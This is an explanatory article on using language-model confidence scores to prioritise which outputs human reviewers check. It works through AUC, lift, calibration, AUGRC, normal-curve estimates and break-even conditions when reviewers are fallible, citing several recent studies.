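# Using model confidence to choose which outputs humans review: how much discrimination is enough

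## Reviewing some outputs and not others: the basic measures

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can label documents, answer factual questions and copy figures out of reports faster than anyone can read the results. People can check some of the outputs and accept the rest unchecked. To choose which to check, they can use a number that most models can supply with each output, meant to show how likely it is to be right, and start with the lowest. How much this helps depends on how well the number separates wrong outputs from right ones.

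Suppose a model has produced 1,000 outputs, 100 of them are wrong, and staff have time to check 100. The error rate, the share of all outputs that are wrong before any review, is 10%. The review budget, the share of outputs that staff can check, is also 10%. If staff pick 100 outputs at random, they will find about 10 of the wrong ones. If they check the 100 with the lowest confidence scores, and the scores rank every wrong output below every correct one, they will find all 100. Any claimed gain should be measured against random review of the same number of outputs, because random review also finds some errors.

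### What counts as confidence

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each one. The simplest confidence score comes from those probabilities. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) averages the log-probability over the tokens of the final answer, excluding the reasoning before it. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) also divides by the length of the answer, since long answers would otherwise score low merely for being long. But the score measures the probability of one wording, and a right answer that can be worded in many ways can have a low probability in each. A variant called P(True) avoids this problem by giving the model the question and its own answer. The score is then the probability that the model replies "True" rather than "False".

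Confidence can also be a number the model states. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) prompt the model to report a confidence figure with its answer, then divide that figure by 100. They also use agreement among repeated answers. If the model answers the same question ten times and seven replies name the same year, the confidence in that year is 0.7. Free-form replies can mean the same thing in different words, so semantic entropy, a measure that Zhang and colleagues also test, groups them by meaning. It gives lower confidence the more the replies are spread across groups.

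Researchers with access to a model's internal activations can train a probe, a small classifier that uses them to estimate whether an answer is right. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to models that forecast real-world events. Unlike the other scores, a probe must be trained on answers already marked right or wrong.

### AUC and the review queue

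AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct output has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. (The letters stand for "area under the curve"; papers also write AUROC or type-2 AUROC.) Sarfati and colleagues explain it as a bet: draw one correct and one incorrect prediction, bet that the correct one has the higher confidence, and AUC is how often the bet wins. A tie counts as half a win. In symbols,

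AUC = (wins + ½ × ties) ÷ (number of right outputs × number of wrong outputs).

Five outputs are enough to work it through.

| Output | Confidence | Actually |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | right |
| B | 0.90 | right |
| C | 0.80 | wrong |
| D | 0.60 | right |
| E | 0.60 | wrong |

Three right outputs and two wrong ones make six pairs of one right and one wrong output. Outputs A and B have higher confidence than C, and D has lower. A and B also have higher confidence than E, and D has the same. Counting the tie as half, the right output has the higher confidence in 4.5 of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. A score with no relation to correctness would average an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one would reach 1. An AUC below 0.5 means the wrong outputs tend to have the higher confidence.

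Del and colleagues measured three mid-sized open models on 17 tasks. A single stated confidence score had an average AUC of 0.71 in mathematics, 0.74 in other science and technical subjects and 0.69 in the humanities, with law at 0.57. Agreement between two answers did no better in mathematics and worse in the other two areas (0.67 and 0.63), probably in part because two answers can only match or differ, which leaves many ties. Averaging the two signals, still from only two answers, gave AUCs of 0.84, 0.80 and 0.75 in the three areas.

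An overall AUC can hide large differences between subjects. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026), a dataset of answers and stated confidence from 33 frontier models on 1,500 exam-style questions, includes a model with an overall AUC of 0.71. Its AUC was 0.89 on applied subjects but 0.49, no better than chance, on natural science. AUC depends on both the model and the material, so a figure from one set of questions is weak evidence about a review queue with different content.

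The remaining measures describe the queue itself. Capture rate is the share of all wrong outputs that fall among those reviewed. Lift is capture rate divided by review budget, so that 1 means no better than random review. Queue precision is the share of reviewed outputs that are wrong. If reviewers of the five outputs work upward from the lowest confidence, the figures are these:

| Reviewed | Review budget | Capture rate | Lift | Queue precision |
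|---|---|---|---|---|
| D or E, by coin toss | 20% | 25% on average | 1.25 | 50% on average |
| D and E | 40% | 50% | 1.25 | 50% |
| C, D and E | 60% | 100% | 1.67 | 67% |

Random review would have a queue precision of 40% at every budget, because 40% of the five outputs are wrong. Lift is also queue precision divided by error rate (50% ÷ 40% = 1.25), which is useful when a paper reports only one of the two measures. Queue precision cannot exceed 100%, so lift cannot exceed 1 divided by the error rate, however good the confidence score is. That limit is 10 for the 1,000 outputs, and it would be 2 if half of all outputs were wrong.

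AUC does not determine the lift at a given budget. Suppose the right outputs had confidence 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80, and the wrong ones 0.90 and 0.60. The AUC is again 0.75, but now the output with the lowest confidence is certain to be wrong, so checking one output gives a lift of 2.5 instead of 1.25. AUC summarizes the whole ranking, but a reviewer with a small budget sees only the bottom of it, so converting an AUC into a number of errors found requires a further assumption about how the scores are spread.

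Results published by Zhang and colleagues allow the same calculations on real data. They studied when a model should decline to answer, so their queue consists of withheld answers that no person reviewed, but the arithmetic is the same. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, got about 40% of a set of trivia questions wrong (a rate inferred from their results), and they withheld the 27% of answers with the lowest confidence. Withholding answers at random would have given a queue precision of 40%. For the same model and answers, using average token probability as the confidence score raised precision only to 44%, a lift of 1.1, while P(True) raised it to 75%, a lift of 1.9, and semantic entropy to 87%, a lift of 2.2.

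### Calibration is a separate property

A confidence score is calibrated if about 80% of the outputs given 80% confidence are right, and likewise at other levels. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups outputs with similar confidence and averages the gap between each group's average confidence and its actual accuracy, weighting groups by size. AUC measures discrimination, which is how well the score separates right outputs from wrong ones. A score can be well calibrated but discriminate poorly, or the reverse.

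If all 1,000 outputs are given a confidence of 90%, the calibration is perfect, because 900 of them are right. But the AUC is 0.5, and since every output is tied, the 100 that staff review are a random draw, in which they find about 10 errors. If the 900 right outputs are instead given 99% and the 100 wrong ones 98%, the 98% is absurd as a probability, because none of those outputs is right. But the AUC is 1, and staff who review the lowest 100 find all 100 errors.

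Some measured confidence scores are well calibrated but barely discriminate, and others come close to the reverse. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) evaluates probes meant to flag one kind of failure, a conflict over time in a model's stored knowledge. Their calibration error was below 0.02, but their AUC for separating conflict cases from the rest ranged from 0.47 to 0.66 depending on the model. The failure was rare, and the probes had in effect learned its base rate. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found that confidence in several open models separated right from wrong predictions well but had a high calibration error.

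Calibration is still useful for deciding how much review to pay for, because the average of a calibrated score gives the expected number of errors in a batch. But the average doesn't show which outputs are wrong. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulates a well-calibrated score with an AUC of 0.71 and an error rate of 25%. Reducing errors to 5% of the remaining answers means discarding 52% of the valid ones. If people reviewed the discarded answers instead, they would have to check about 62% of all outputs, and nearly two in three of those would be valid.

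Rescaling confidences is the common way to fix poor calibration, but it doesn't change the review queue as long as the order stays the same. Squaring the five confidences in the toy set gives 0.90, 0.81, 0.64, 0.36 and 0.36. Their average drops from 0.77 to 0.61, much closer to the true accuracy of 0.60. The ranking doesn't change, so the AUC is still 0.75, and reviewers with time for two outputs still open D and E.

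That holds for changes to the finished score, but a change made earlier in the calculation can reorder the outputs. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) tunes a single number that sharpens or flattens the token probabilities before the model's repeated answers are drawn. With this tuning, the AUC of one entropy measure rose from 0.57 to 0.78 for one model on a reading-comprehension set.

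Rounding can also change the order of the queue, because it turns small differences into ties. Many models produce ties even without rounding, because their confidence values crowd at one or a few levels, usually the top. This is called saturation, and it is common when models rate their own answers. If 950 of the 1,000 outputs have a confidence of exactly 100%, a reviewer with 100 checks uses the first 50 on the outputs with lower confidence and picks the other 50 at random from the 950.

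### Two quantities under one name

Many models sort items into two classes, such as posts that break a platform's rules and posts that do not. Papers on such models often report how well the score separates the two classes. They also call this measure AUC, but class AUC is a better name. It is the probability that a randomly chosen violating post has a higher violation score than a randomly chosen non-violating one. It does not measure whether confidence predicts correctness.

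The two can come apart completely. Let three violating posts have violation scores of 0.60, 0.55 and 0.30, and two harmless posts 0.20 and 0.10. Every violating post outscores every harmless one, so the class AUC is a perfect 1. With the usual cut-off at 0.5, the model labels the post at 0.30 harmless, which is its one mistake. Its confidence in each label is the score for the side it chose: 0.60, 0.55, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90. The mistaken label, at 0.70, sits above two right ones and below two others. The AUC is 0.5, and a reviewer who opens the two least confident labels finds no error at all. (A better cut-off would have prevented the mistake, but that is a repair to the classifier and not to the review queue.)

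Psychologists who study human judgement have long distinguished the two as type 1 and type 2, and some recent work on language models has adopted the distinction. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) treats telling two stimuli apart as type 1 and telling one's own right answers from one's own wrong ones as type 2. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) reports both kinds of AUC and shows how one can affect the other. In its first experiment, models sorted items into perceived and imagined. They were right about every imagined item, but their average confidence was lower than on perceived items (5.51 against 5.77 on a six-point scale). An AUC over all items would mix that difference between the classes with the difference between right and wrong answers. The same paper leaves the type 2 AUC undefined when confidence never varies, where the half-credit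 rule for ties would give 0.5. The quickest way to check what a published AUC measures is to find out which two groups make up the pairs.

### Three uses of confidence

In the example of the 1,000 outputs, staff use confidence to rank outputs for a fixed review budget. They sort the outputs by confidence and review the lowest 100, breaking ties at random. Only the order matters, so AUC is the relevant measure and poor calibration does no harm.

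A threshold rule instead sends every output with confidence below some level, say 0.70, to review, so the length of the queue depends on the scores rather than being set in advance. In the toy set, this rule selects D and E. Squaring the scores doesn't change their ranking, but the rule then selects C as well. Which outputs are reviewed therefore depends on the scale of the scores as well as their order, and a saturated model may give no output a score below the threshold.

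In both of these uses, a person looks at the model's output and decides whether to change it. The correction rate is the share of reviewed wrong outputs that the person fixes, and the spoiling rate is the share of reviewed right outputs that the person makes wrong. If a queue of 100 outputs contains 30 wrong ones, a reviewer with a correction rate of 80% and a spoiling rate of 10% fixes 24 of the wrong outputs and spoils 7 of the 70 right ones. Review therefore adds 17 right outputs, compared with 30 if the reviewer made no mistakes.

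The third use is replacement, in which the human's answer replaces the model's when confidence is below the threshold. Routing means choosing whose answer to use for each item. Much of the theory of routing comes from systems in which a small model hands hard cases to a larger one. Rabanser, Rauschmayr and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What I Don't Know*, compare such systems with random hand-over and with an ideal in which the small model hands over exactly the cases it gets wrong. They assume that the larger model is never wrong where the small one is right, so the spoiling rate is zero. Under that assumption, even random hand-over helps. If the small model's error rate is 10%, ideal hand-over gains ten times as much per item handed over as random hand-over, until all the small model's mistakes have been handed over.

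Human reviewers do not fully fit the assumption. Suppose a reviewer answers each item from scratch and is right 85% of the time, whether or not the model was right. On the 100-item queue with 30 wrong outputs, the reviewer gets 85 right and the model got 70, so review adds 15 correct answers. On 100 items drawn at random from the original 1,000, the model got about 90 right, so replacing its answers with the reviewer's loses about 5.

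## How many more errors a given AUC finds

Suppose that reviewers fix every wrong output they see and leave every right one alone, and that the lowest-confidence outputs take no longer to check than randomly chosen ones. The benefit of review is then the number of wrong outputs in the review queue, and the benefit of using confidence is how many more wrong outputs the queue contains than a random sample of the same size.

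AUC and the error rate exactly determine how many more errors are found on average across all possible review budgets. For a single budget, the number also depends on how the scores are distributed. Except where a paper is named, the figures below are calculated from the formulas, not taken from a study.

### The average over all budgets

Staff review outputs in order of confidence, starting with the lowest. If 30% of the outputs come before a particular wrong one, staff reach it with any budget above 30%, which is 70% of the range from zero to 100%. That 70% is also the share of outputs that come after it. The same holds for every wrong output, so the capture rate, averaged over all budgets, equals the average share of outputs that come after a wrong one.

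Those outputs are partly wrong and partly right. Let p be the error rate. Wrong outputs make up a share p of the total, and on average half of them stand behind any given wrong output, because in every pair of wrong outputs one is behind the other. Right outputs make up the remaining 1 − p. The share of them that stand behind a wrong output is, on average, the probability that a right output has higher confidence than a wrong one, which is the AUC. Adding the two parts gives

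average capture rate = p/2 + (1 − p) × AUC.

The toy set of five outputs has an error rate of 0.4 and an AUC of 0.75, so the formula gives 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.65. Direct calculation also gives 0.65, as the area under straight lines joining the capture rates of 0, 25%, 50%, 100%, 100% and 100% for zero to five outputs reviewed.

Random review catches 10% of errors at a budget of 10%, 80% at a budget of 80%, and half of them on average. Subtracting that half leaves

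average gain over random review = (1 − p) × (AUC − ½).

If 100 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, an AUC of 0.6 raises the capture rate by an average of 0.9 × 0.1, or 9 percentage points, which means nine more errors found. Each further 0.1 of AUC adds another nine. If 500 of the 1,000 were wrong, the same AUC would raise the capture rate by only 5 points, but that would mean 25 more errors found. A higher error rate therefore reduces the gain as a share of the errors but can increase the number of extra errors found.

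Gulati and Wunder (2026) prove the formula for average capture in *Auditing the Judge*, a study of language models that grade their own answers to mathematics problems. The result is older than their study, and *Improving Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2020) credits an equivalent identity to Tufféry (2011). In that version, the area under the curve of capture rate against budget is less than the AUC by p × (AUC − ½), which rearranges into the formula above.

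The average gives a review budget of 80% the same weight as a budget of 5%. Few teams that ration review can check 80% of their outputs, so much of what AUC measures concerns outputs they never review.

### AUGRC, the average number of errors missed

The same average can be taken over the errors that review misses. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, define generalized risk as the share of all outputs that are both wrong and accepted without review. Their measure, AUGRC (the area under the generalized risk coverage curve), averages this over all budgets. At any one budget the share missed is p × (1 − capture rate), so putting in the average capture rate gives their formula:

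AUGRC = p(1 − p)(1 − AUC) + p²/2.

A lower AUGRC is better. With an error rate of 10%, a random score has an AUGRC of 0.05, meaning that an average of 50 wrong outputs per 1,000 go out unreviewed. An AUC of 0.6 lowers this to 41, the same reduction of nine errors as before. A perfect ranking still leaves 5, because the average includes review budgets too small to cover all the errors.

AUGRC is also the probability that, of two outputs drawn at random, the first is wrong and has higher confidence than the second. Traub and colleagues describe it as the probability that both are wrong or that only one is wrong and has the higher confidence, which is twice as large. For a random score, their description gives p, while their formula gives p/2.

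Traub and colleagues proposed AUGRC as a replacement for an older measure, AURC, which averages the error rate among the accepted outputs only. When very few outputs have been accepted, a single error raises that rate sharply, so AURC depends heavily on the most confident mistakes. In a ranking of 1,000 outputs, an error at the very top counts about eleven times as much as an error in the middle under AURC, and twice as much under AUGRC. In one comparison of two image classifiers, the one with lower accuracy and lower AUC had the better AURC, because the other had made a few errors at very high confidence. Many of the images misclassified with such high confidence were ambiguous or mislabelled.

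AUGRC is useful for comparing models with different error rates. A model with an error rate of 20% and an AUC of 0.8 leaves an average of 52 unreviewed errors per 1,000 outputs, while one with an error rate of 10% and an AUC of 0.6 leaves 41. The second model does better on this measure because it makes fewer errors, even though its confidence score is much weaker.

When two confidence scores are compared on the same outputs, AUGRC adds nothing to AUC, because the error rate is the same for both scores and the two measures always agree on which is better. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), a paper on selective prediction for rare diseases, confirms the formula relating the two measures to within 0.00001 on its own runs, and therefore does not use AUGRC as an independent check. It also reports a comparison in which one score was better over the whole curve but the other was better by 8.2 percentage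 points at a single 10% operating point, although neither difference was statistically clear.

### Errors found at one budget

To convert an AUC into the number of errors found at a given review budget, people usually assume that confidence follows two bell curves, one for wrong outputs and one for right ones. This binormal model is by far the most frequently used of its kind, according to *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* (2018). In its simplest version, the two curves are equally wide, and the curve for right outputs is shifted towards higher confidence by d standard deviations.

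The AUC determines d. Take the confidence of a random right output and subtract that of a random wrong one. The difference also follows a bell curve, with mean d and standard deviation √2, and the AUC is the probability that it is above zero. Write Φ(x) for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and Φ⁻¹ for the reverse operation. Then AUC = Φ(d/√2), and so

d = √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUC).

*Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* (2023) includes a short proof and uses the relation to simulate scores with a chosen AUC.

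The remaining step is to find the confidence level t below which staff review everything. With the wrong outputs centred on zero, a share Φ(t) of them lies below t, and so does a share Φ(t − d) of the right ones. The two groups together must fill the review budget b:

p × Φ(t) + (1 − p) × Φ(t − d) = b.

*Algorithmic Insurance* (2021) uses the same mixture of two curves to convert scores into ranks. A spreadsheet can solve the equation for t, and the capture rate is Φ(t).

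For an AUC of 0.6, d is 0.36, so the two curves mostly overlap. With 1,000 outputs, 100 of them wrong and 100 reviewed, t is −0.97. 16.7% of the wrong outputs and 9.3% of the right ones fall below t, so the 100 reviewed outputs include about 17 wrong and 83 right. The table gives the number of errors found in this case, with more reviews, and with a higher error rate.

| AUC | 100 wrong, 100 reviewed | 100 wrong, 200 reviewed | 300 wrong, 100 reviewed |
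|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (random review) | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| 0.55 | 13 | 25 | 37 |
| 0.6 | 17 | 30 | 44 |
| 0.7 | 26 | 42 | 60 |
| 0.8 | 38 | 57 | 77 |
| 0.9 | 56 | 76 | 93 |
| 1 (perfect ranking) | 100 | 100 | 100 |

In the first column, even an AUC of 0.6 lets reviewers find two-thirds more errors than random review. They would need 167 random checks to find as many errors as in 100 checks chosen by confidence. Finding twice as many errors as random review requires an AUC of about 0.64, and finding half of all the errors requires about 0.87.

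At lower AUCs, most errors still get through. With an AUC of 0.6, 83 of the 100 wrong outputs go out unreviewed, compared with 90 under random review. Gulati and Wunder give the error rate among unreviewed outputs as p × (1 − capture rate) ÷ (1 − b). For this queue, that rate is 10% under random review, 9.3% at an AUC of 0.6 and 4.9% at an AUC of 0.9. An AUC of 0.6 can therefore be correctly described either as finding two-thirds more errors than random review or as lowering the error rate of unreviewed outputs by 0.7 percentage points.

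Doubling the number of outputs checked from 100 to 200 finds fewer than twice as many errors, because the model is more confident in the second hundred. At an AUC of 0.9, reviewers find 56 errors in the first hundred outputs and 20 in the next hundred, so lift falls from 5.6 to 3.8. At 0.6, they find 17 and then 13, and lift falls from 1.7 to 1.5. In both cases, the second hundred still contains more errors than the 10 expected in a random hundred.

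A higher error rate also lowers lift. When 300 outputs are wrong instead of 100, an AUC of 0.6 finds 44 errors where random review finds 30. Lift falls from 1.7 to 1.5, but the number of extra errors found rises from 7 to 14. Shmueli (2019), in *Lift Up and Act! Classifier Performance in Resource-Constrained Applications*, shows this effect of the error rate on lift with data from a bank's telephone campaign. She trained one classifier to predict which customers would accept an offer, then drew test samples in which 5%, 11.7% or 20% of customers had accepted. For small numbers of calls, lift was highest in the samples where acceptances were rarest.

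### The ceiling on lift

Part of that effect arises because lift can't exceed 1/p, since a queue can't contain more errors than outputs. If 300 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, reviewing 100 at random already finds 30 errors, so even a perfect score finds only 3.3 times as many.

A second limit applies once the review budget b is larger than the error rate. Lift is the capture rate divided by b, and the capture rate can't exceed 1, so lift can't exceed 1/b. If 100 of 1,000 outputs are wrong and reviewers check 200, the limit is 5 instead of 10.

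A better confidence score finds few additional errors when review already catches nearly as many as it can. In the column with 300 wrong outputs, going from an AUC of 0.9 to a perfect ranking finds 7 more errors, compared with 44 more in the column with 100 wrong outputs and 100 reviewed.

Gulati and Wunder's results include both situations. They asked three open models to solve problems from two mathematics test sets, GSM8K and the harder MATH, and then to judge their own solutions. One confidence score was the probability the model gave to "yes" when asked whether its solution was correct. The other came from a probe trained on the model's activations during the same judgement. For each score, they counted how many of the wrong answers were among the 5% of answers with the lowest scores.

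On MATH, Llama 3.1 8B got 49.4% of the answers wrong, so lift could not exceed 2.02. The probe had an AUC of 0.865, and the lowest-confidence 5% of answers contained 10.1% of the errors, so lift reached that ceiling and practically every answer in the queue was wrong. On GSM8K, Gemma 3 12B got only 6.1% of the answers wrong. The probe had a similar AUC, 0.879, but the lowest-confidence 5% contained 48.7% of the errors, a lift of 9.7 against a ceiling of 16.4. The lower lift on MATH does not show that the first probe was much worse, because no probe could have found more errors there with the same review budget.

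### How well the normal curves fit real queues

Papers that report the AUC, error rate and capture rate together can be used to test the normal-curve model. Gulati and Wunder report all three, as does Wang's *Confidently Wrong* (2026), which uses questions about company filings that require finding figures and calculating with them. Wang compares a probe with P(True), in which the language model judges its own answer. The normal-curve column below uses only the error rate, AUC and budget from each paper.

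| Source and test | Score | Error rate | AUC | Budget | Capture, normal curves | Capture, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Qwen3-8B | P(True) | 30% | 0.69 | 20% | 35% | 37% |
| Wang, Qwen3-8B | probe | 30% | 0.79 | 20% | 43% | 45% |
| Wang, Llama-3.1-8B | P(True) | 40% | 0.70 | 20% | 33% | 36% |
| Wang, Llama-3.1-8B | probe | 40% | 0.76 | 20% | 37% | 38% |
| Gulati and Wunder, Gemma 3 12B, MATH | own verdict | 18% | 0.82 | 5% | 20% | 20% |
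| Gulati and Wunder, Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | own verdict | 18% | 0.70 | 5% | 13% | 12% |
| Gulati and Wunder, Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | own verdict | 8% | 0.87 | 5% | 35% | 31% |
| Gulati and Wunder, Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | probe | 8% | 0.86 | 5% | 33% | 40% |
| Gulati and Wunder, Gemma 3 12B, GSM8K | own verdict | 6% | 0.85 | 5% | 34% | 26% |
| Gulati and Wunder, Gemma 3 12B, GSM8K | probe | 6% | 0.88 | 5% | 40% | 49% |

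For Wang's data, the model's estimates are slightly low each time, but within about three points. That is close enough for planning, and the comparison includes AUCs around 0.7, which many confidence scores reach. For example, using P(True) to choose a fifth of Qwen3-8B's answers for review would catch 37% of the errors, compared with 20% if the answers were chosen at random.

The large misses are all in the last four rows, where errors are rare and the budget is small. They go in both directions, so no single correction would fix them. Ranking by the probes put more of the errors at the very bottom than the bell curves predict, and ranking by the models' own verdicts put fewer there. Some of the gap may be noise, because Gemma 3 12B made only about 80 errors on GSM8K and the queue held 66 answers.

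The two Qwen2.5 rows show why the misses matter. The model's own verdict had a higher AUC than the probe, 0.873 against 0.858, but the difference was small enough to be chance. Choosing between them by AUC would have meant picking the verdict or treating the two as tied. Yet at a 5% review budget, the probe's queue contained 40.2% of the errors and the verdict's 30.8%, or about 43 errors against 33, a larger difference than chance would explain. By a 20% budget, the two were indistinguishable again.

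### Three queues with the same AUC

In a simpler example, three scores all have an AUC of 0.6 on the earlier set of 1,000 outputs, 100 of them wrong, but rank those outputs differently.

The first score gives the lowest confidence to 20 wrong outputs, a fifth of the errors, and leaves the other 980 outputs tied. Each of those 20 ranks below every right output, and the remaining wrong outputs tie with the right ones, so the AUC is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × ½ = 0.6. Staff with 100 checks find those 20 errors first. They spend the other 80 checks at random on the 980 tied outputs and find another 6.5 errors on average, for a total of 26.5.

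The second score follows the normal curves and finds about 17.

The third score gives the highest confidence to a fifth of the 900 correct outputs (180) and leaves the other 820 outputs tied, including all 100 errors. The AUC is again 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × ½ = 0.6. But staff who check the lowest-confidence outputs first are choosing at random from those 820, so their 100 checks find about 12 errors, only slightly more than the 10 they would expect to find with no score.

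| Outputs reviewed | Random review | Isolates a fifth of the errors | Normal curves | Clears a fifth of the right outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 20 | 4 | 2 |
| 100 | 10 | 27 | 17 | 12 |
| 200 | 20 | 35 | 30 | 24 |
| 500 | 50 | 59 | 63 | 61 |
| 820 | 82 | 85 | 89 | 100 |

The order reverses as the budget grows. With 820 checks, staff using the third score find every error, while staff using the first still miss 15. Averaged over all budgets, staff find 59% of the errors with each of the three scores, as the formula implies. The first score is best for a team that can check a tenth of its outputs, while the third is best for finding outputs that can safely be skipped.

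Unequal widths have a similar effect within the binormal model. If confidence is spread 1.5 times as widely for wrong outputs as for right ones, more of the wrong outputs fall in the low tail, and reviewers find 27 errors in the first 100 checks at an AUC of 0.6. If it is spread only two-thirds as widely, the low tail consists mostly of right outputs, and reviewers find 7 errors at the same AUC, fewer than they would find by random review. An AUC above 0.5 guarantees a gain on average over budgets, but not at a team's particular budget.

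The logical limits are wider still. Suppose the 100 outputs with the lowest confidence are all right, the next 100 are all wrong, and the other 800 are right. The AUC is 800/900, or 0.89, but staff who check the lowest 100 find no errors. With an AUC of 0.6, the first 100 checks could find anywhere from 0 to 62 errors. No real score is likely to reach either extreme, but a model might come close to the example above if it gave low confidence to a class of difficult questions that it usually answered correctly.

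A small change to a good ranking can also raise the AUC while reducing the number of errors found at some review budgets. Shmueli ranks 24 items, 12 of which are the kind being sought, with an AUC of 0.938. Swapping two pairs of items raises the AUC to 0.951. Checking the first six or seven items then finds one fewer of the sought items than before, while checking the first 12 to 15 finds one more. She recommends choosing between classifiers by lift at the intended budget when resources are limited, and the same advice applies to confidence scores.

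Even at the right budget, the capture rate doesn't show which errors the queue contains. Wang drew eight new answers to every question a model had got wrong and to a random sample of those it had got right, and called the original answer confident if all eight agreed with it. For Llama-3.1-8B, reviewing the 20% of answers with the lowest P(True) would catch 36% of all errors but only 7% of the confident ones. Random review would catch 20% of each. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 37% and 23%. If readers are also least likely to question the confident errors, a queue with a respectable lift can miss the errors that most need review. The probe caught more of the confident errors, 26% for Llama-3.1-8B and 40% for Qwen3-8B.

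### No minimum AUC without costs or mistakes

If reviewers catch every error they check and using the scores adds no cost, this arithmetic sets no minimum AUC. In the normal model, an AUC of 0.55 finds 13 errors where random review finds 10. Finding the extra three takes no extra work or money, since staff make the same 100 checks either way and the model has already produced the scores. For a million outputs, with the same error rate and the same share reviewed, the gain is about 3,000 errors.

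Under these assumptions, a lift even slightly above 1 at the chosen budget is worth taking, provided it was measured on enough outputs to rule out chance. The lift has to be measured at that budget because a score can have an AUC well above 0.5 and still do worse than random review near the bottom of the ranking.

A threshold such as "do not use confidence below an AUC of 0.7" must therefore be justified by something other than how well confidence ranks the outputs. Low-confidence outputs may take longer to check, the score may cost money to compute, or reviewers may fail to fix the errors they see and introduce errors into some correct outputs. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues more generally that review priority should depend on how likely an output is to be wrong, whether intervention can help, and the intervention's impact and cost.

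## The break-even point when reviewers are fallible and reviews cost time

A low-confidence queue can contain more errors than a random sample and still be a worse use of reviewers' time.

### Errors fixed minus right answers spoiled

Suppose staff review n outputs with queue precision π, correction rate k and spoiling rate s. They fix nπk wrong outputs and spoil n(1 − π)s right ones, so

net gain = n × [πk − (1 − π)s].

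Review does more good than harm only if π, the share of reviewed outputs that are wrong, exceeds s/(k + s), where k is the share of wrong outputs the reviewer fixes and s is the share of right outputs the reviewer spoils. For a reviewer who fixes 80% of wrong outputs and spoils 10% of right ones, the threshold is 11%. In the running example of 1,000 outputs with 100 wrong, a random hundred contains 10 wrong ones, so this reviewer fixes 8, spoils 9 and leaves the batch slightly worse. If a confidence score with an AUC of only 0.6 is used to pick the hundred, about 17 of them are wrong, and the same reviewer improves the batch by fixing 13 or 14 and spoiling 8.

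Correction rates can be far below 80%. In an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025), physicians who reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients caught about a quarter to a third of the planted errors (cited in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, 2026). With a correction rate of 30% and a spoiling rate of 10%, more than a quarter of the queue must be wrong for review to fix more errors than it introduces.

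A low correction rate reduces the benefit of review as much as poor selection does. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates the use of AI to flag payment errors in SNAP, the US food-assistance programme, and counts how many jurisdictions would reach a target. If staff check only flagged cases, 17 jurisdictions reach it when the AI flags 60% of detectable errors and staff fix 80% of those, and 17 also reach it when the AI flags 80% and staff fix 60%. In both cases staff fix 48% of the detectable errors.

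### Beating random review in the same amount of time

A fair comparison gives the low-confidence queue and random review the same number of reviewer hours. Leave spoiling aside for the moment. The harm that an hour of random review prevents is the number of outputs checked, times the error rate, times the average correction rate, times the average harm of an error. For an hour on the low-confidence queue, queue precision replaces the error rate, and the other quantities take their values for low-confidence outputs. Since lift is queue precision divided by error rate, the low-confidence queue prevents more harm if

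lift > (average correction rate ÷ correction rate on low-confidence errors) × (average harm ÷ harm of low-confidence errors) × (time per low-confidence output ÷ average time).

With equal harm and equal time, a lift of 1.3 pays only if the correction rate on low-confidence errors is at least 77% of the average rate, because 1 ÷ 1.3 = 0.77. At a lift of 1.7, the minimum is 59%. A reviewer who fixes 80% of errors on average would need to fix at least 62% of low-confidence errors in one case and 47% in the other. (In the normal-curve model, with 10% of outputs wrong and 10% reviewed, these lifts correspond to AUCs of about 0.55 and 0.6.)

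The three ratios multiply, so two small disadvantages can cancel a respectable lift. The table assumes equal harm.

| Correction rate on low-confidence errors, relative to average | Time per low-confidence output, relative to average | Lift needed | Errors fixed per hour at lift 1.3 (random = 1) | Errors fixed per hour at lift 1.7 (random = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1.00 | 1.30 | 1.70 |
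| 80% | 1 | 1.25 | 1.04 | 1.36 |
| 90% | 1.25 | 1.39 | 0.94 | 1.22 |
| 80% | 1.25 | 1.56 | 0.83 | 1.09 |
| 70% | 1.5 | 2.14 | 0.61 | 0.79 |

The break-even lift also depends on how much harm the errors do. If low-confidence errors do half as much harm as average ones, reviewing low-confidence outputs with a lift of 1.7 prevents only 85% as much harm as random review, even when correction rates and review times are equal.

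The formula must use the lift for the number of outputs staff get through. If random outputs take two minutes each to review and low-confidence ones take three, the time for 100 random checks covers only 67 low-confidence ones. Under the normal curves with an AUC of 0.6, those 67 contain about 12 errors, compared with 10 in the 100 random outputs, so the longer review time removes most of the advantage.

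Spoiling can raise or lower the break-even point. If reviewers spoil right outputs at the same rate everywhere, they do less damage in the low-confidence queue, because it contains fewer right outputs. For example, if reviewers correct 80% of errors on average and spoil 10% of right outputs, the minimum correction rate on the queue at a lift of 1.3 drops from 77% to 74% of the average rate. But reviewers may spoil right answers more easily when the question is ambiguous. If the spoiling rate doubles to 20% on the queue with 17 wrong outputs, reviewers fix about 14 outputs and spoil about 17, which is worse than both random review and no review.

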